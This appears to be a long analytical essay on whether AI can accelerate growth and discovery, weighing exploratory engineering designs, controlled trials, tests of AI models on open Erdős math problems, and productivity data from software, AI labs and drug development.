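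Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a panel that would last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. It uses two layers of perovskite, a tandem design like the one that exceeded the single-material limit. Iron–air batteries store power for the night, and a transmission line carries the power 1,000 km. This system would generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days and could double in about 7. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and delays in construction and supply raise it to 16. Doubling times across his four designs range from 9 to 23 days.

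The distance to the users affects the payback time most, because a longer line needs more metal. With batteries included, the payback time is about 5 days for a 100 km line and 28 days for a 3,000 km one. Unproven parts also matter. Researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but using a simpler one would reduce the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%. The film, which has to survive a year outdoors, has no comparable substitute, and firms don't yet make perovskite tandem cells on a large scale.

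Binder also allows for "decades of engineering advances" before anyone builds the system, so his figure of 16 days describes how fast it could spread once it works. The figure is a limit on growth rather than a forecast, because constraints other than energy might slow it.

Binder calculates that if robots did the work using today's production methods, the American economy could double no faster than about every 7 months. Energy limits growth more than any other sector, but even if all energy were free, the doubling time would fall only to about 5.5 months, because machine tools and steel would then be the limit. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up because of their long supply chains, and says that first principles are less useful for studying them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard industrial data and puts the doubling time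 of a fully automated economy at roughly a year. A note introducing an online repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, concludes that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler's own proposal is the clearest warning about this method. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he designed machines that would build products by placing molecules in exact positions, and calculated how the machines would perform. More than thirty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

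Critics disagree about why. The chemist Richard Smalley said in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) records that a year earlier he had said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, and that those who call it possible probably underestimate how long it will take. The physicist Richard Jones accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them (*Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Soft Machines). It is not yet known whether anyone can make Drexler's rigid, diamond-like version.

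The economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics permits Drexler's machines, but he argues in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* that we can infer very little from this about when they will arrive. He guessed in 2013 that engineers had made 10 to 30% of the necessary progress in 27 years, and that one to three centuries of work remained. One reader replied that this assumes humans do the work, which leaves open the question of how much faster AI could do it. Drexler has said that the time required is unknown, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for CO2 emissions*.

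A lack of money may explain part of the delay. Szabo describes a "product desert" between existing technology and nanotechnology, meaning that few of the intermediate steps would yield products anyone would pay for. Early rockets, by contrast, had military funding. If the lack of sellable products is the main obstacle, cheap AI researchers would help by lowering development costs, even if they were no cleverer than human chemists.

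None of these studies estimates how long AI would take to develop the technology, which Epoch AI's third step requires. That estimate depends heavily on how many experiments the work will need. Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering partly by arguing, correctly, that finding a plausible route is easier than predicting when people will complete it, but the third step requires the harder kind of estimate.

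### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI would need far fewer experiments than people do. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, they accept that thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't make technology advance a thousand times faster. But they argue that engineers adapt when experiments are harder to run. Programmers write software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, because they can test a change in seconds. Engineers can't repair a distant space probe, so they spend years getting it right before launch and equip it with general-purpose instruments for experiments they think of later.

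An AI that thinks very fast would find every experiment slow, so it would have reason to approach most problems the way engineers approach space probes. It could replace some tests with simulations, as roboticists already do when they train robots in virtual worlds, and learn more from each test it runs.

Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a test can detect the contamination in a mixture. Testing the samples one at a time could take 1,023 tests, but ten are enough if each sample is labeled with a different ten-digit binary number. The first test uses a mixture of all the samples whose first digit is 1, the second uses a mixture of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Together, the results give the contaminated sample's number, because each test is positive only if the corresponding digit is 1. The ten tests can run in parallel, so if each takes a year, the answer arrives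 after one year instead of up to 1,023. Getting it sooner would require a faster test, however well the testing is planned.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI could find a way around a bottleneck. For example, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium that makes them all. It could also avoid a test by building something that works whichever theory is right. They say that engineers did this with GPS satellites, which carried one clock with Einstein's correction and one without.

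The historical evidence is mixed. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows that people can remove a bottleneck. But the project still took 13 years, and the better equipment was ready only near the end.

They also argue that physicists didn't need to wait for the 1919 eclipse to accept Einstein's theory of gravity, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The example is stronger than they make it, because in 1911 Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and he found the mistake through theory before anyone had measured the bending. But he could check the final theory against Mercury's orbit without new observations only because astronomers had recorded the planet's position for generations.

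### Why some problems still need feedback

Space probes have a similar advantage because the laws of motion are known and space is nearly empty, so engineers can calculate a path to Jupiter. They also test the parts on the ground for years, in vacuum chambers and on vibrating tables. Even so, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Nobody can calculate what a new drug will do in a human body with nearly as much confidence. Magee and Frey (2006), in *Experimentation and its Role in Engineering Design*, propose that engineers design best when they run experiments in sequence and adapt to the results, which is hard if every test must run at once.

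Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more broadly that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack records of most kinds of work. Programming is an exception because programmers have left behind the work itself, not just descriptions of it. For most other jobs, he thinks, training on text is like learning chess from commentary instead of games.

An AI that learns more from each example would still need relevant examples. Without real results, nobody can tell whether success in a simulation would carry over to reality. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, no simulation can include customers' decisions about a new product before they make them.

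Reed doubts that AI could invent a better way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The obvious objection to his argument is that AI could invent one anyway, then pick up each skill quickly once it had access to the real world. He calls his own claims bombastic, and he is mostly writing about skills such as running a company or winning an election. His argument is less convincing for an engineering problem with known physics, where a simulator can capture most of what matters. His claim that AI has no useful data in most fields also seems too strong. Einstein had no measurements of starlight bending when he developed general relativity, but he could check the theory against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit.

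These arguments apply to different problems, and a few features help to tell which is which.

| | Reasoning can replace many experiments | Real feedback is hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Known and possible to compute | Unknown or too complex to compute |
| Existing data | Plentiful but not fully understood | Missing |
| Order of tests | Many can run at once | Each depends on the last |
| Sign of success | A quick, reliable measurement | Years of use, or other people's choices |
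| Remaining doubt | One design can allow for every possibility | Each possibility needs a different design |

A communication satellite fits the middle column almost perfectly, and a drug for ageing mostly fits the last one. Many problems fall between them. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had already measured many thousands, but a drug developer needs to know more than a protein's shape. A problem's features can also change. A reliable biomarker would show sooner whether a drug for ageing was working, even though the biology would be the same.

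### Which calculations people remember

Epoch AI concedes that it chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to support its case, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. We don't know how many people made similar calculations, and two successes would be impressive out of four but not out of four hundred. The nanotechnology example doesn't correct this bias, because it is also famous and may still succeed. Epoch AI adds that futurists' forecasts have a reasonable record overall, but most of those weren't engineering designs.

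The method also needs settled science, so it suits rockets, satellites and solar panels much better than medicines. Nobody can draw up a conservative design for a drug against ageing, because too little is known about the biology it would have to change. Even a complete collection of exploratory designs would therefore include too many technologies whose problems can be solved by calculation, and would make technology in general look less dependent on experiments than it is.

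## Controlled trials and tests on fixed sets of problems

The most direct way to measure returns to intelligence is to give more of it to some people but not others and keep everything else the same. Where that is impractical, researchers can fix a list of problems in advance and count both failures and successes. Several groups have now done one or the other with AI. Their trials are small and their problem lists are mostly mathematical, but unlike the historical records, these studies come from researchers who deliberately added intelligence or reported what it failed to do.

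### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either help from mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The best models already outscored experts on written tests of how to plan and troubleshoot such work, so the AI group had something like an expert adviser. Yet only 5.2% of that group (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the group without AI.

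So few people finished that the trial could have missed even a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, so that ten people finished instead of five, the difference could easily have been due to chance. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

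The trial is good evidence that a model can score high on a written test without being able to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but the reason is less clear. Laboratory work may require manual skill that nobody can learn from text, in which case a better model would add little. Or the novices may not have known what to ask or how to apply the answers, and a better model might fix that by asking them the right questions.

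### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The trial gave 16 programmers who already had the practical skill 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which means the programmers worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

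Forethought collected guesses from AI researchers about AI help that nobody has had yet. If programmers can't tell whether AI sped up work they have just finished, those guesses deserve even less trust.

METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, roughly a 1.2-fold speed-up, although the interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. It decided to redesign the experiment.

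Both intervals include zero, but the change in the first group is suggestive. It came within a year of the 2025 result, and is a reason to reconsider any conclusion from that result that something other than intelligence limits experienced programmers. The second round also shows that such trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

### Sixty-eight open problems

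Mathematics allows cleaner tests because a computer can check the answers. AI has already had some major successes there. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, for instance, found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture and said he used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to do it. But we can't infer a success rate from such announcements without knowing how many problems people tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such results "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August 2026 and put the cost at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

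One test uses a fixed set of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, so the share that models solve can be calculated. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included a problem only if a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

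Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

The third, problem 1 in Bloom's catalogue, dates from 1931. The aim is to choose n different whole numbers so that no two groups of them have the same sum, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) satisfy the condition on sums. Erdős conjectured that no other choice could make the largest number smaller by more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any factor, some long enough list beats the powers of two by at least that factor.

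Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved conjectures.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Luck can't explain this pattern. If every attempt on every problem had the same chance of success, about 7%, the odds of solving problem 74 in all six attempts would be less than one in a million. The same model, with similar tools, solved some problems every time and most never. The work needed no laboratory, as with Sherry and Thompson's algorithms, and Bloom had picked all the problems for their difficulty. So problems can differ sharply even within one branch of one subject, as the problem-by-problem view predicts.

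We still can't tell from the zeros what Astra lacked. It may have needed a better idea or more time to find one, or it may have had the right argument and run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The original proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. For a problem like that, the missing input is a library of checked theorems, which people or AI could write once and then reuse. Some of the 68 may even be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic axioms, which would be a true limit.

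A success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier system that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and settled nine, or 2.5%. Astra's rate of 3% is almost the same, but Bloom chose problems for Astra that were much harder than the usual Erdős problem, so we can infer little from the two rates about how the systems compare.

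The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Nature reports that in the second round, anonymous specialists judged that the best of four systems had solved 6 out of 10. All four systems failed on the same three problems. People had already found a short proof for each of those, so the systems didn't fail because the problems were unsolvable. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI claimed that at least five of its ten first-round answers were probably correct, after withdrawing its claim that another was. The rise from five to six shows almost nothing about progress, because the second round used new problems.

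### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

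Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the share of open problems the model solves, because the 372 are families of results, not solved problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* points out that some of the results are only partial solutions. Counting those as successes makes the 9% rate too high, as do errors that nobody has found yet.

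The rate could also be too low. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more problems. A few of the best-known results, including a proof of the Hodge Conjecture for one class of objects and a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't follow the standard procedure. They show what the model can do under some conditions, but they shouldn't count toward a success rate for the standard procedure.

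The larger difficulty is knowing what the 4,000 problems were, because OpenAI hasn't published the ones its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked it to. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, because they are so specialised or run against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed them, and OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, "open" covers both problems that generations of mathematicians failed to solve and problems that nobody had tried. A high success rate on the second kind would mostly show that mathematics has many neglected questions, like the algorithm families that have had little attention.

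OpenAI has still disclosed more than it did in August, when it gave no count of attempts. Even a rough count shows that most attempts produced nothing the company chose to publish.

### What others have checked

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. That makes an error in the argument very unlikely, although a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Human readers have to check the arguments for the rest.

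A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* quotes the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend, who expects people to find more errors. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

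By late November, mathematicians had begun to review individual manuscripts but were far from having reviewed the whole collection. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group on how to release the work, and the group stressed that taking part was not an endorsement. Reading the papers is slow even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

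DeBardeleben sees the release as an early case of AI producing results faster than people can check and absorb them, which makes validation the scarce input. That seems right for the manuscripts without Lean proofs. But AI can also write Lean proofs, so checking may be only a temporary bottleneck in mathematics. Understanding why a result is true, and what else follows from it, may take people longer.

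### Questions without a proof checker

AI research also happens mostly on computers, but no program can check whether an answer to an open-ended research question is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

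Two cases can't establish a rate, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the agents could do the work that a computer can test, such as getting a program to run, and failed at the work that took an expert to assess. This resembles Reed's argument that AI gets good at what it can practise. Something similar may be true of mathematics, because the Erdős set tests only whether a model can answer questions that other people thought worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

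Research judgement is a kind of reasoning, and later models may be better at it, so none of this makes it a bottleneck in the way that a shortage of particle accelerators is.

### Unsolved or bottlenecked?

At the start of September, Astra, the best model at the time, had failed on 63 of the 68 Erdős conjectures. It had made 172 failed attempts, trying most of the 63 more than once. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, 12 more than Astra had found. OpenAI's October release contained many of the solutions. Astra's failures therefore didn't mean that all 63 problems were out of reach, since about a fifth of them were solved within eight weeks.

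A problem is unsolved if nobody has yet managed to solve it with the reasoning available. It is bottlenecked only if better or more plentiful reasoning would help little. A failed attempt is almost no evidence that a problem is bottlenecked, because a model scores zero both on a problem that needs slightly more intelligence and on one that no intelligence could solve. Nobody could have told from the zeros of four models that a fifth would settle a question from 1931.

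The 12 later solutions don't measure the returns to intelligence either. Epoch AI's list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI's model was new, but it also worked without Epoch AI's $300 limit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from higher spending.

To find out, someone would have to run successive models on the same problems, with the same budget and tools, and then run the older models again with more money. There are three main outcomes for any problem:

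- If a newer model solves it for $300 and the older one keeps failing even at $3,000, the problem needed better reasoning.
- If the older model also solves it at $3,000, the problem needed more reasoning, which falling prices may be enough to supply.
- If several generations of models fail at every budget while similar problems fall around it, the case for some other obstacle gets stronger. It could be a missing library of theorems, or a statement that nobody can prove or disprove.

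The third result could never be conclusive, because the next model might still succeed. But it would be much better evidence than a single failure, and the problems where it occurred would be the ones to examine closely for a specific obstacle.

Epoch AI's set suits this purpose because its problems and budget are fixed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a second set of unsolved problems with a similar aim. Both sets will become less useful as solutions are published, because later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem whose solution appeared before a model's training data ends, so a model trained on data up to November could have at most 51 of the 68 left to try. The remaining problems will also be harder on average than those dropped, so the success rate could fall even as models improve. A fair comparison of two models would have to use only problems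 that were new to both.

The same design would work outside mathematics, although it would cost more. Hong and colleagues could repeat their trial with much better models and enough participants to rule out a large gain. If the completion rate stayed near 5%, lack of advice would probably not be the novices' bottleneck. A third group could then get several weeks of practice at the bench and no AI. If far more of that group finished, manual skill would be the likely bottleneck for novices, and the next step would be to test whether experienced laboratory workers gain more from AI than beginners do.

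## AI in working research

Researchers and programmers now use AI in their daily work, which produces far more data than a trial with 16 or 153 people. When AI speeds up one step of a job, the data can show whether the later steps keep up and whether people produce more finished results. The data are weaker evidence about causes, because people mostly chose for themselves whether to use AI.

### Record graphs in mathematics

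The degree–diameter problem asks how large a network can be if each point connects directly to at most a given number of others (the degree) and can reach every other point within a given number of steps (the diameter). For example, how many airports can there be if each has direct flights to at most four others and any airport can be reached from any other in at most five flights? The largest such network found so far has 364 airports. The upper limit given by the Moore bound is 485, because the first airport reaches at most 4 others, each of those reaches at most 3 new ones, and so on, which gives 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324.

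A public table lists the records for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counts 192 records replaced in 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the 126 entries. He warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the count doesn't establish that AI caused the increase.

Earlier progress was much slower, though. In *Sixty Years of the Degree-Diameter Problem*, Comellas (2023) wrote that progress over the previous fifteen years was limited to a few small graphs that were hard to find. In *New results on the degree-diameter problem for undirected graphs*, Comellas (2025) presented just fourteen new records since a 2013 survey.

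Counting records gives a gain of two points the same weight as a doubling. UPC's *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs*, the online version of the table, shows how much the gains vary even when the diameter is fixed at 5.

| Degree | Record before 2026 | Record in late November 2026 | Gain | Share of the Moore bound reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 364 (from 1981) | 364 | None | 75% |
| 6 | 1,404 (from 2006) | 1,518 | 8% | 32% |
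| 7 | 2,756 (from 1994) | 2,810 | 2% | 26% |
| 9 | 8,268 (from 2012) | 9,020 | 9% | 21% |
| 10 | 13,203 (from 2024) | 33,397 | 153% | 45% |

The contributors of all four new records in this table say they used AI. The record for degree 10 rose by only a few percent in August 2026, when two people searched among networks of a familiar type. In September one of them, Rishabh Rajiv, more than doubled the record by folding a highly symmetrical structure called a generalised hexagon. The 1981 record for degree 4 came from folding a smaller generalised hexagon. The larger one lacks the symmetry that the old method needed, but has another that works. So the biggest gain came from adapting a 45-year-old idea, although we can't tell how much the AI contributed to the adaptation.

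One contributor did publish a transcript. In *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem*, Mizuno (2026) raised two records by 18% and 11% after six days of conversation with ChatGPT in an ordinary browser. Most approaches in the first 21 exchanges failed. Mizuno then asked ChatGPT for a new principle, and a mathematical reason to expect it to work, before trying anything else. The central idea appeared in the 23rd exchange. Mizuno supplied no part of the construction, but he decided when to abandon a line of search.

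AI may also have helped by getting more people to try. In *Table of Large Degree/Diameter Graphs*, Comellas (2026) says that about a dozen of his 2024 results came from a program he had written by 1994 and has barely changed since. Apparently, anyone willing to run an old program on a newer computer could have set some records. The models also still depend on such programs. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked without tools and built a network of 203 points for the airport example, little more than half the record.

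A computer can easily check a new record by measuring every distance in the network, but explaining the record can take longer. For one of the November records, UPC lists the graph but notes that the contributor gave no information about how it was constructed. Some old records, including the one from 1981 and UPC's 1998 record for degree 3 and diameter 6, remain unbeaten despite everything people have tried. Those graphs might already be the largest possible, or finding larger ones might need an idea that nobody has had.

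### More code than finished software

Researchers can follow software work from the first line of code to the user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task alone.

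| Stage of the work | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 180% more commits to 30% more releases. These totals add up estimates from different groups of programmers, so no single group was observed making the whole gain. But the groups show similar patterns, and two tools without AI had far smaller effects.

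Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly each stage depends on human work. Their best fit gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of −3 in Benjamin Jones's model, a much tighter bottleneck than the −1 he mostly uses. If the output of one stage becomes x times as large and people put in the same effort at the next, that stage's output is multiplied by roughly

(0.75x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

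Even if x is infinite, the result is only 1.59. Applied five times, from lines of code to releases, the formula predicts that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%. This suggests that the agents also helped with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues conclude, and that the bottleneck moves as the tools improve. The formula is a simplification fitted only to the autocomplete results, so its exact limits deserve little confidence.

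Releases may also have risen only slightly because programmers put more changes into each one. A programmer who put twice as much into each release but released no more often would appear to have gained nothing. Demirer and colleagues also can't measure software quality directly.

So far, people don't seem to be using more software, even though more is being released. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten early ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and use them. If people lack the time, the limit is outside software development, and better programming tools won't remove it.

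### A company that set out to double its output

Data from a single company can show more of what happens between writing code and using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm gave its staff AI coding tools without usage limits.

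The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. The new pull requests were larger and contained more features and bug fixes. The increase didn't come mainly from developers working longer or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the code than people did. A firm bottleneck in human review should have stopped output from rising, but the company changed how it reviewed code and output kept rising. The share of changes it later had to reverse stayed flat, so the new approach doesn't seem to have caused obvious damage, although misunderstood code could still cause trouble later.

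The gains were larger in projects started since 2022 and barely present in older ones, even though the firm had bought the same tools for both. This may be because parts of old software depend on one another in ways that make them harder to change. He and colleagues regard the firm as an unusually favourable case, so other companies may gain less. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, so doubling their number doesn't mean that customers received twice as much useful software.

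### AI laboratories measuring themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures about their own research that nobody outside the companies has confirmed. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every human workday. OpenAI also reported faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter. It called the figures preliminary, and more computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments.

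Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

A simple calculation suggests that this is not evidence of a severe bottleneck. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI's figure means 4.1 times as much research labour as people provide alone. The table applies Forethought's formula for AI research, with computing power fixed and ρ again measuring how easily labour can replace it.

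| Research labour compared with people alone | Speed-up if ρ is −1 | If ρ is −0.4 | If ρ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 3.9 times | 10 times |

With 4.1 times the labour, research would barely double in speed even under the most optimistic of these assumptions. So we can't infer which value of ρ is right from the lack of a sustained doubling. The predictions differ widely only once AI supplies far more labour. This comparison also applies one company's labour count to another's rate of progress, and neither company held its computing power fixed.

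The number of hours an agent works is a poor measure of how much research it does, because eight hours of its work may take a good researcher anywhere from an hour to a month. It would be better to compare how long it takes to reach the same research result with and without agents, using the same computing power.

### From a protein's shape to a medicine

AlphaFold sped up one step of biology. Working out a protein's structure by experiment could take months or years, while AlphaFold can predict many structures in minutes. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) give much of the credit to CASP, a regular competition in which biologists set protein structures for others to predict. CASP gave researchers a clear goal and a consistent way to measure progress. A later version of AlphaFold,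 AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules, and improves on earlier methods by at least 50%.

AlphaFold gives little direct help with most of the work of developing a drug. Benjamin Jones uses the example of a cancer drug. Even after researchers know the shape of the relevant protein, they have to learn how chemical changes to it affect its activity in a cell. Then they have to find a compound that disrupts the cancer enough without harming the patient too much, and test it in cells, animals and people.

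Rentosertib, originally called ISM001-055, was the first fully AI-designed drug to reach phase II trials. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico starts looking for a target |
| February 2021 | It selects a molecule to develop |
| November 2021 | The first volunteer receives it |
| 2023 | A phase II trial begins |
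| June 2025 | The phase II results appear in a journal |

Channing and Ghosh say that development took less than 18 months and about a tenth of the usual cost, but those figures can't cover the trials, because more than four years passed between choosing the molecule and publishing the phase II results. The phase II trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 ml of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20 ml, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Showing that such a drug works usually takes a much larger trial lasting about a year.

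Suppose finding a drug candidate takes 4.5 years and testing it in people takes 7.5. If faster design cut the first step to 1.5 years, the total would fall from 12 years to 9, so drugs would arrive 1.3 times as fast. Even if the first step took no time, drugs would arrive only 1.6 times as fast.

But if AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each took just as long. The early evidence is mixed. Analysts at the Boston Consulting Group counted AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, which is better than usual. In phase II, which starts to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Ten is too few to rule out a real improvement, and the count is now almost three years old.

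Some treatments can also reach patients sooner. BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and American regulators authorised it within a year. Doctors already knew a lot about its safety, and during the pandemic there were many patients whose outcomes were clear within weeks. A new drug for a disease that progresses slowly has none of these advantages.

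*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains why clinical trials could become harder to run as AI improves. Difficulty recruiting volunteers already delays many trials or ends them early. If AI designs treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer suitable people to choose from. A new drug also has to improve on existing treatments, which becomes harder as those treatments get better.

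The history of drug development suggests that savings in the laboratory may not reach patients. Tomašev and colleagues cite a finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computers and faster screening of compounds. AI might still reduce that cost by choosing better targets or helping to recruit patients. But old medical records and simulations can't simply replace trials. Doctors may have given a drug to patients who were already likely to recover, and a simulation can leave out an important side effect.

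### Predicted materials and real ones

In materials science, prediction is even further ahead of testing. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023 and marked about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Channing and Ghosh report that the predictions include 52,000 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might be useful in batteries. They also report that outside researchers have made 736 of the predicted structures.

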